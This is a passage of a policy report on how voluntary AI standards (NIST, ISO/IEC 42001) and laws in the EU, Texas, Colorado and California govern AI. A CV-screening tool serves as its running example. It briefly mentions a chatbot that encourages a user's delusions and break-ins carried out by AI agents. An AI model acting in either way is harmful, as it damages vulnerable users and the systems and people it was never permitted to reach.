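The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is predictable, but the Act has gaps. Robodebt used fixed arithmetic, which falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, and a general chatbot that encourages a user's delusions isn't on the high-risk list. The Commission has to review the list every year (European Commission, 2025). In its first review, in May 2026, it found no immediate need to change the list, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An organisation following NIST's framework could have treated either system as dangerous from the start, but nobody could have forced it to.

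### What the vendor and the employer must do

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The vendor of a CV tool has six main tasks:

1. **Risk management.** It identifies foreseeable risks to people, including those from foreseeable misuse, and tests the tool against limits it has set in advance.
2. **Data.** It uses relevant and sufficiently representative data, looks for bias, and states what the data are supposed to measure.
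3. **Records.** It writes technical documentation and builds the tool to log its own activity.
4. **Human oversight.** It designs the tool so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it.
5. **Accuracy and security.** It achieves an appropriate level of both and declares the accuracy figures in the instructions.
6. **Quality management.** It runs a documented system for doing all of this consistently.

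The data duty addresses the mistake in the patient-ranking tool that Obermeyer's team studied, which used next year's cost to measure need for care. A vendor required to write down that assumption would at least have put it where a regulator could question it. The nearest equivalent in the NIST core is the phrase "construct validation" in Map 2.3.

The Act is stricter than NIST about how to manage risk but no stricter about numbers, since it sets no maximum error rate. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal ranks safeguards much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, with safe design first. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", and the vendor makes the first judgement. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using ALARP, the safety engineers' test of what is reasonably practicable, to interpret "acceptable" here. On that reading, a vendor could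 not accept a fault that it could cheaply remove.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets out duties for the employer. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the regulator.

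It must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory rejections could qualify. The American agencies' voluntary advice on control incidents does not cover such rejections.

### Who checks, and what they can do

A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before sale to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the next steps, in which the vendor signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product or its paperwork, and registers the tool in an EU database.

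Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of a CV tool does the assessment itself. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can need an outside body to do it. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore involves more independent checking before launch than the Act does, though mainly of the organisation's management.

Once a system is on sale, the Act gives national regulators much more power over a company than an ISO auditor has over a client. Regulators can demand documentation and training data and, under certain conditions, source code. They can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. They can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act if they find it still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

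The maximum fines, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Breaking the vendor's or employer's main duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving regulators false or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to a large company, so a supermarket chain with a turnover of €4 billion could pay up to €120 million for ignoring its duties as an employer. The lower figure applies to a small company, so a vendor with a turnover of €8 million would face at most €240,000. Regulators have to consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether it was deliberate, so most fines should be well below these limits.

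The European Commission's AI Office supervises many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the office power to inspect premises and to charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of refusal.

Many countries have been slower. They had until August 2025 to name their regulators, but a year later only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission which office to contact, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. A €15 million fine will not deter anyone in a country that has no regulator to impose it.

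### What applies in December 2026

Little of this binds the vendor or the employer yet. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start, and postponed them. The timetable is now:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first group of practices; a duty to train staff, which the Omnibus has since weakened |
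| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including openness about chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generators must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring (originally August 2026) |
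| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (originally August 2027) |

According to the regulation, the postponement was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were missing, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. When the Commission proposed the delay, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called it a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate" and predicted that it would harm consumers, Euronews (2025) reported. These points can both be true, because vendors could hardly follow unfinished guidance and applicants have to wait 16 more months for protection.

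Some applicants will wait much longer, because a vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of its CV tool before 2 December 2027 can go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An employer could buy the tool in 2030 and still owe applicants none of the new protections. The exemption rewards a vendor for releasing early and then leaving the product alone, which is a poor incentive if the product has a fault. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

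The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system and the duty to tell applicants about the tool, but it did not postpone Article 86 itself. It is therefore unclear whether applicants can use the right before December 2027, and they may not know that the tool was used.

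In the meantime, employers still have to obey discrimination law, and EU data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by a machine. The Omnibus also lets vendors and employers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes bias testing easier but, for now, mostly doesn't require it.

### One CV tool under three sets of rules

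The CV tool described earlier wrongly rejects qualified applicants with a career break 6 percentage points more often than other qualified applicants, which is within the supermarket chain's limit of 10. If the chain operates in the EU and the vendor first sells the tool in January 2028, the exemption for older systems doesn't cover it.

If the chain uses the NIST framework, it records its 10-point limit and the 6-point gap, accepts the risk, and starts using the tool. It does not have to show this record to anyone outside the chain.

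To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the chain must also assess how the tool affects people, justify leaving out certain controls, and show an auditor samples of its records, but it can keep its 10-point limit.

Under the Act, the vendor must look for the gap before selling the tool and try to remove it by changing the design. The vendor might still judge a 6-point gap acceptable, but a regulator that disagrees can demand the test data and order the vendor to fix or withdraw the tool. The chain's 10-point limit won't protect either company. The chain must also tell applicants about the tool and have a properly trained recruiter oversee it.

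| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, for this tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The employer | The employer | The vendor at first, but a regulator can overrule it |
| What is mandatory? | Nothing | Seven clauses, for organisations that want a certificate | The vendor's six tasks; the employer's oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to applicants |
| Who verifies? | Nobody outside has to | An auditor whom the employer pays | The vendor before sale, regulators afterwards |
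| What can a rejected applicant do? | Appeal, if the employer has set up a way to | Report a concern to the employer or complain to the certifier | Ask the employer for an explanation and complain to a regulator |
| What happens on a breach? | Nothing | The organisation corrects the fault or risks losing its certificate | Orders to correct or withdraw the tool, and fines |

The applicant's position improves only slightly under the Act. The explanation she receives must cover the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. She might learn that a two-year break lowered her score, but probably not that the tool makes this mistake unusually often, since that only becomes visible across hundreds of applicants. Regulators must take complaints into account in their work, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but they don't have to award her compensation or an interview. She would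 still need discrimination or data protection law to get those.

### The case for voluntary standards

NIST took 18 months to go from its first public request for information to a finished framework. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the AI Act, recounts that the European Commission published a draft of the law in April 2021 and that the final text took more than three years. Job applicants will have waited more than six and a half years from that draft for the hiring rules. This is a strong argument for having voluntary standards in the meantime, but a weaker one against ever passing a law, particularly since the latest delay happened partly because the bodies writing Europe's technical standards were late. Legislators can also act quickly. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about nine months, while NIST has spent nearly twice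 that long on a revision it hasn't finished.

Voluntary standards can also fit an organisation's circumstances better. A café owner who uses a ranking tool on twelve applicants can read all twelve CVs herself, whereas a chain with 10,000 applicants depends on the tool. NIST's framework allows the café owner to do much less than the chain to manage the risk, but the Act lists both uses as high-risk. In practice the difference is smaller, because the vendor does most of the legal work once for all its customers, and the Act lets it decide which tests and limits suit the tool's purpose. The flexibility of a voluntary standard also has a drawback, since it would let the chain skip useful tests as well as sparing the café owner pointless paperwork.

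Standards cross borders more easily than laws do. A Canadian vendor can show the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to customers in Germany, Japan and the United States, while each country's laws may require something different. But the EU's AI Act covers foreign vendors that sell in the EU, and some companies abroad whose systems produce results for use there. An international certificate also standardises practice less than it seems to, since a bank and a supermarket could both hold one.

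Cost matters most to small companies. The NIST framework is free, and a start-up can begin with the parts it can afford. EU legislators have partly accepted this argument by letting small and medium-sized companies use simpler technical documentation and a simpler quality system. The Omnibus extended some of this relief to companies with up to about 750 employees. Exempting small vendors entirely would be harder to defend. A vendor with 40 staff would score three million applications a year if it had 300 customers that each received 10,000. If it saved money by not testing the tool, any errors would harm the applicants.

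### The case for law

A voluntary standard applies only to companies that choose to adopt it, and these are probably more careful than average already. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord, and no one could require them to. The AI Act covers every company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, except those covered by the exemption for older systems. Some companies will still break the law, and a regulator without staff may not notice, but a customer or competitor who discovers a breach can report it to the regulator.

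Careful companies may want a law as well. Suppose two vendors would each charge €50,000 a year for a CV tool, and proper bias testing adds €5,000. If buyers can't tell the tested tool from the untested one, the careful vendor loses sales or absorbs the cost. A law that requires both to test removes this disadvantage and solves the free-riding problem that weakens voluntary programmes. The objection is that paperwork is a fixed cost, which a large vendor can spread over more customers, so a badly designed law could give large companies an advantage over small ones.

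Remedies are harder to provide voluntarily because a company has little reason to help people build a case against it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that people who don't know why a system turned them down cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. This is the best reason for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. But the Act's standard list of finable breaches doesn't include a refusal to explain. Unless the AI Office is responsible for the system, the penalty depends on national law, so an applicant's right may be stronger in some countries than in others.

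Another question is who should decide how much risk the public bears. Voters can remove legislators but not a company's directors. Legislators can weaken rules too, as they did with the Omnibus, but the Commission had to publish its proposal, and Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve it, while critics such as Norwood objected in public. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models without adequate safeguards.

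### The American dispute of autumn 2026

These arguments became urgent in Washington after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate on 16 September through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, with compulsory independent audits. They also asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included groups from outside AI safety, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

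The letter acknowledged that voluntary agreements had made development more visible, but argued that they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The accord that followed 13 days later partly met one of the letter's demands. It promised outside audits but did not make them compulsory. An attempt to pass an AI bill in the Senate failed on the day the accord was signed.

Think tanks disagreed about the accord and self-regulation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that self-regulation is not enough and considers how to make AI companies take decisions in the public interest. Londono (2026) was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards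 self-regulation, but accepted that it left questions open.

Anthropic, which signed the accord, was also circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that, under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. By contrast, an EU regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous high-risk system and defend the order in court afterwards. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which the September letter had warned against. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

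A federal law can reduce protection if it replaces stronger state rules with a weak national one. Someone who prefers binding rules in principle might reasonably oppose such a bill, and a company that dislikes regulation might support it.

The November elections changed the prospects for legislation again. Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but a bill also has to get past a president who prefers a light touch. He considers this a good opportunity for modest legislation. Supporters of stronger rules would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so they may have to choose between a modest law and none. Neither the September letter nor Anthropic's draft is mainly about hiring. Even if Congress adopted one of them in full, an American wrongly rejected by a CV tool would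 still depend on discrimination law and whatever her state had passed.

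## How do voluntary standards acquire legal force?

Some US states refer to voluntary standards in their AI laws. Companies do not have to adopt these standards, but doing so can help them defend themselves if the state sues. Europe's AI Act lets companies use certain standards to show that a product is legal. Elsewhere, legislators have required developers to keep their own published promises, buyers have written standards into contracts, and judges have treated standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

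### A safe harbour in Texas

A safe harbour protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named standard. Texas has one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). The Act bans a short list of practices and defines most of them by intent. For example, a company may not use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a worse result for one group does not by itself prove that intent. An employer whose CV tool accidentally penalises career breaks has therefore probably not broken this law and doesn't need its safe harbour.

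Suppose instead that a regional manager deliberately sets the tool to mark down everyone over 50. Only the state attorney general can sue under the Act, and must first give the employer 60 days to fix the violation. If the employer doesn't fix it, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that couldn't.

Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, an employer is not liable for a violation it discovers through feedback or testing, by following state guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the employer "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

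Law firms read this clause differently. DLA Piper (2025) presents compliance with a framework as a safe harbour in itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a protection for companies that find the violation themselves. The second reading is narrower and fits the text better, because the first would leave the clause's last words, "an internal review process", with no purpose. The narrower reading also makes the NIST profile less valuable, since an employer that finds the violation by testing the tool needs no framework.

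### Arguing the defence in court

If the attorney general sued over the manager's setting, the employer would produce a dated report showing that its own reviewers had found the setting. It would also have to show substantial compliance with a framework. It would probably choose the main NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 over NIST's generative AI profile, because a tool that only scores CVs is not generative AI.

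The NIST documents set no threshold for compliance, and the Texas Act does not define "substantially". The attorney general might point out that the employer never compared scores by age. The employer's expert could answer that NIST lets each organisation choose which risks to measure, provided it records the ones it leaves out. The attorney general's expert would reply that, on this reading, almost any company that keeps documentation complies.

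A court would find it hard to rule that the employer tolerated too much error, because NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance. It could more easily check whether the employer followed its own documents. An employer that skipped the yearly tests it had promised would have a weak defence, while one that promised little and kept its word might win. This gives employers a reason to promise less, which is bad for applicants. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help the employer, but only as evidence about its processes.

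The defence works only against the attorney general's action under this Act. A rejected applicant could still sue under federal age discrimination law.

### The defence Colorado repealed

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave voluntary standards a larger role. It required employers that used high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, even if unintentional, and most had to run a risk management programme. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) required the programme to be reasonable in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework.

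The Act also gave a company a defence if it discovered and cured the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and in other respects complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The company had to prove all this, and the defence applied only when the attorney general sued. Unlike the Texas clause, it required compliance with a framework no matter how the company had found the violation.

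No company ever used it. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the new law, calling the old one "pretty aggressive".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO, so the defence no longer exists. The new law focuses on what people can find out and challenge. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the tool's part in the decision. A rejected applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". A company that had paid for certification mainly to use the Colorado defence lost that benefit before it took effect.

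Voluntary standards may still matter in Colorado discrimination cases. The new law requires courts to divide fault between the vendor and the employer according to how much each was to blame, so a vendor with good test records could argue for a smaller share.

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the statement does not bind him, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making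 Technology Act* (2026).

### Harmonised standards in Europe

A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of complying with an EU law. The European Commission and the standards bodies produce one in five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for particular legal requirements. It made its first request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was final.
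2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. National standards bodies nominate most of its experts.
3. The national bodies collect public comments and vote on the draft.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. The presumption begins only then.

Suppose the Commission had cited a standard on data quality and the vendor of a CV tool had followed it. A regulator would have to presume that the tool met the Act's data requirements, as far as the standard covered them, unless it had evidence that the tool's data were unrepresentative. Without a cited standard, the vendor can still sell the tool but has to work out for itself how to show that the tool is legal.

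ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Commission has to cite a standard before it can give that presumption, and the Commission designed its request for standards around the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation set its own limits, and Dhiman warns that voluntary certification and legal conformity are not interchangeable. JTC 21 has therefore been writing a separate standard for the vendor's quality system, prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025.

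The European standards are late, which helped delay the high-risk duties. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. If they don't produce the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, with the same legal effect.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act also provides for codes of practice, which work more quickly. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of the most capable models, who agree to write a safety framework, assess serious risks before release, and report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

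Developers must meet the duties behind the code whether or not they sign it. A signatory can point to the code to show how it meets those duties, while a developer that refuses to sign must show this in some other way. The code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, but it gives developers a method that the Commission has already judged adequate. This is valuable because the AI Office has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

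Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, which is the main difference between declining to sign this code and staying out of the White House accord.

### Promises written into statute

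The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remained voluntary but that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. California did this for frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers had promised in Seoul.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must write, implement and publish a framework, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Each must also explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers must report critical safety incidents and that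 the law protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for a false statement about whether the developer follows its framework.

SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds, and it requires developers only to describe how they approach national and international standards, not to follow them. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped a change like the one Anthropic made to its policy in February 2026. But ignoring a framework published under the law is illegal, while breaking the Seoul commitments brings a company only embarrassment.

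Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Bank examiners and government buyers

Regulators inspect banks regularly, so even optional guidance can affect what banks do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) framework for examiners has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, outside suppliers, testing and internal audit. It focuses on generative AI and agents because separate guidance covers older kinds of models. Most of its advice is worded with "may" or "could". Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks don't have to define a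 separate risk tolerance for it.

A bank that ignores this advice breaks no rule, and a 2021 regulation bars the OCC from penalising a bank merely for departing from guidance. But if a bank lets an AI agent start payments with no limit on the amount, an examiner who has read the framework is more likely to ask about it. The legal force comes from the bank's existing duty to operate safely, under which the examiner can object to the missing limit.

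A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. If a hospital's contract requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the vendor loses it, the hospital can end the contract or claim damages. Governments are especially influential buyers because they spend so much. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to require that large language models bought under new contracts follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These terms bind only vendors that choose to sell to the government. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke them, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

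### Evidence of reasonable care

A person injured by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence, and the court will ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. The company can cite its compliance with a voluntary standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the injured person can also cite the standard to show that the company skipped a widely recommended test.

A company that follows common practice can still be found negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few other tug owners supplied them. The appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later proposed a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a company is careless if it fails to take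 a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital could spend $40,000 to test a sepsis alarm on its own patients' records. The test would cut the chance of serious harm from 10% to 2%, and the harm would amount to $2 million.

- Expected harm prevented: (0.10 − 0.02) × $2,000,000 = $160,000.
- Cost of the test: $40,000.

On these figures, the hospital should have run the test, even if it had recorded a 10% risk as within its tolerance under the NIST framework. A court can therefore decide that an organisation accepted too much risk, which NIST would not do. Negligence law is less useful to a rejected job applicant, because it mostly compensates people for physical injury and property damage.

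California considered giving companies much stronger protection. An early version of a bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given civil immunity to developers whose AI a designated private body had certified. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not include that immunity. It makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a jury can hear that the developer passed an audit and still find it liable.

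Companies do not have to hire a state-approved auditor. An auditor may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors.

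### Deceptive claims

A company that advertises its safety promises also takes on a legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Ignoring the NIST framework is legal, but a vendor that falsely advertises that it follows the framework may be breaking the law.

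In December 2024, the FTC used this power against IntelliVision, alleging that the company had advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without evidence. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to misrepresent the software's accuracy or its performance across groups. It could face penalties for breaking that agreement, while Buolamwini and Gebru could only embarrass the companies they tested.

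In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

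These inquiries have not produced findings. A subpoena obliges a company to hand over evidence but doesn't establish wrongdoing. The commissioners can issue a complaint if the evidence gives them reason to believe the company broke the law, but a complaint is still an allegation. The company can then settle, often without admitting anything, or contest the case until a judge or the commission rules. An inquiry can still be expensive, and Anthropic has said this one could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

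Deception law perversely lets a company reduce its legal risk by promising less. A company that says "we take fairness seriously" instead of "we test every model for bias before release" gives the FTC little to check. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish something specific.

### Who decides what the law requires?

Legal recognition gives a company a better reason to adopt a standard, but it also gives whoever writes the standard some influence over the law:

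| Law | Document that matters | Who can change the document |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | Latest NIST Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework | NIST or another standards body |
| EU AI Act | Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, but the Commission decides whether to cite the result |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework | The developer, if it publishes its reasons |
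| Negligence law | Any standard that helps show what careful companies do | Its authors, but the court decides how much it counts |

The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. If NIST rewrites the profile, the conditions for the safe harbour change without a vote by the Texas legislature. The White House has already told NIST to remove certain subjects from its main risk framework, so a federal instruction about wording could alter a defence in a state court. Citing a fixed version would avoid this, but Texas would have to update its law whenever the technology changed.

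The concern in Europe is who sits on the standards committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. Decisions about how much bias is acceptable are partly political, but the job applicants they affect are no better placed to attend years of committee meetings than they were to attend NIST's workshops. The Commission checks standards before citing them, which is a safeguard, but by then the committee has made most of the choices.

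People also need to be able to read the rules that affect them. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission had to release several toy safety standards requested by two non-profit organisations, because the public interest in reading the law outweighed the standards bodies' reasons for keeping them behind a paywall. A rejected applicant should therefore have a stronger claim to free access to a harmonised AI standard than to ISO/IEC 42001.

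Industry does not always welcome official recognition. BSA, a software industry association, argued that California's bill on auditors could favour particular methods too early and make state-approved auditors seem necessary where other checks would work better. The warning is reasonable while experts disagree about how to measure AI risk. The bill's final wording reduces the danger because it lets a court reject a weak audit, whereas the immunity in the original bill would have bound the court to the auditor's judgement.

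## Do organisations follow voluntary standards, and does harm fall?

A law that rewards companies for following a standard helps job applicants only if companies follow it and their software then makes fewer mistakes. Researchers have to measure adoption, compliance and effect separately. An organisation adopts a standard when it says it uses it, and complies when it carries out the standard's recommendations. The effect is the change in harm compared with what would have happened otherwise. An employer could say it uses the NIST framework but never apply it. It could also work through every subcategory and still reject as many qualified applicants as before, because it tested its CV tool for the wrong fault.

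### Adoption

Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations that use the NIST framework, because anyone can download it without registering and NIST doesn't require users to report back. Organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to count, but ISO's survey for 2024 gives no total for them. Consultants and software vendors quote exact percentages of companies that have adopted one or the other, but the widely repeated figures have no traceable source and are best ignored.

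Even a genuine survey could overstate how many companies use a standard, because managers who care about AI governance are probably more likely to reply. Suppose a trade association writes to 2,000 companies, 200 reply, and 120 of those say they use the NIST framework. The association could announce that 60% of respondents use it, but if none of the other 1,800 companies do, the true share is 6%.

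Adoption is easier to measure among frontier developers because there are few of them and they make their commitments in public. Sixteen companies made the White House commitments of 2023, and twenty made the Seoul commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Nearly all the leading American developers have therefore adopted at least one set of commitments or a safety framework. The employers, hospitals and banks that buy AI are far more numerous, and it is unknown how many of them have adopted a voluntary standard.

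### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on the eight promises they had made. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

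The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies earned full marks for watermarking AI-made pictures and sound, but several of them made no models that produce either. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST's safety institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

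Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 20.8%, so 22.9% must be wrong and 17% is more plausible.

Wang's team cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher because their business practices already matched the commitments.

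### When a company publishes nothing

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't mean that the company broke its promise, since only one of the eight promises was a promise to publish. How much to read into silence depends on what the company promised:

- **Reporting what a model can do and where it fails.** Publication is the promise, so silence breaks it. Even OpenAI lost points here, for not adequately reporting its model's limits and appropriate uses.
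- **Rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses.** A reward attracts nobody if nobody has heard of it. The eight companies that scored zero on this promise either had no such scheme or had one that could hardly work.
- **Protecting model weights.** A company may sensibly keep quiet about its locks. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their precautions, so complete silence is hard to justify on security grounds.

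A company's public statements can also be wrong in its favour, even when it is honest. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the screening programs behind its chemical and biological safeguards, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so for most of a year nobody could have learned of it from Anthropic's public documents.

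### The Seoul frameworks

Lily Stelling and three colleagues assessed the twelve frontier safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Their December 2025 paper scores each one against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or said clearly when they would pause development.

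Twenty companies had promised a framework in Seoul, so at least eight had not produced one that the researchers could assess. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the criteria require much more than the companies promised. A company could keep its Seoul promise and still score badly. The researchers also graded the written frameworks rather than the companies' testing, which might be better or worse than the documents suggest.

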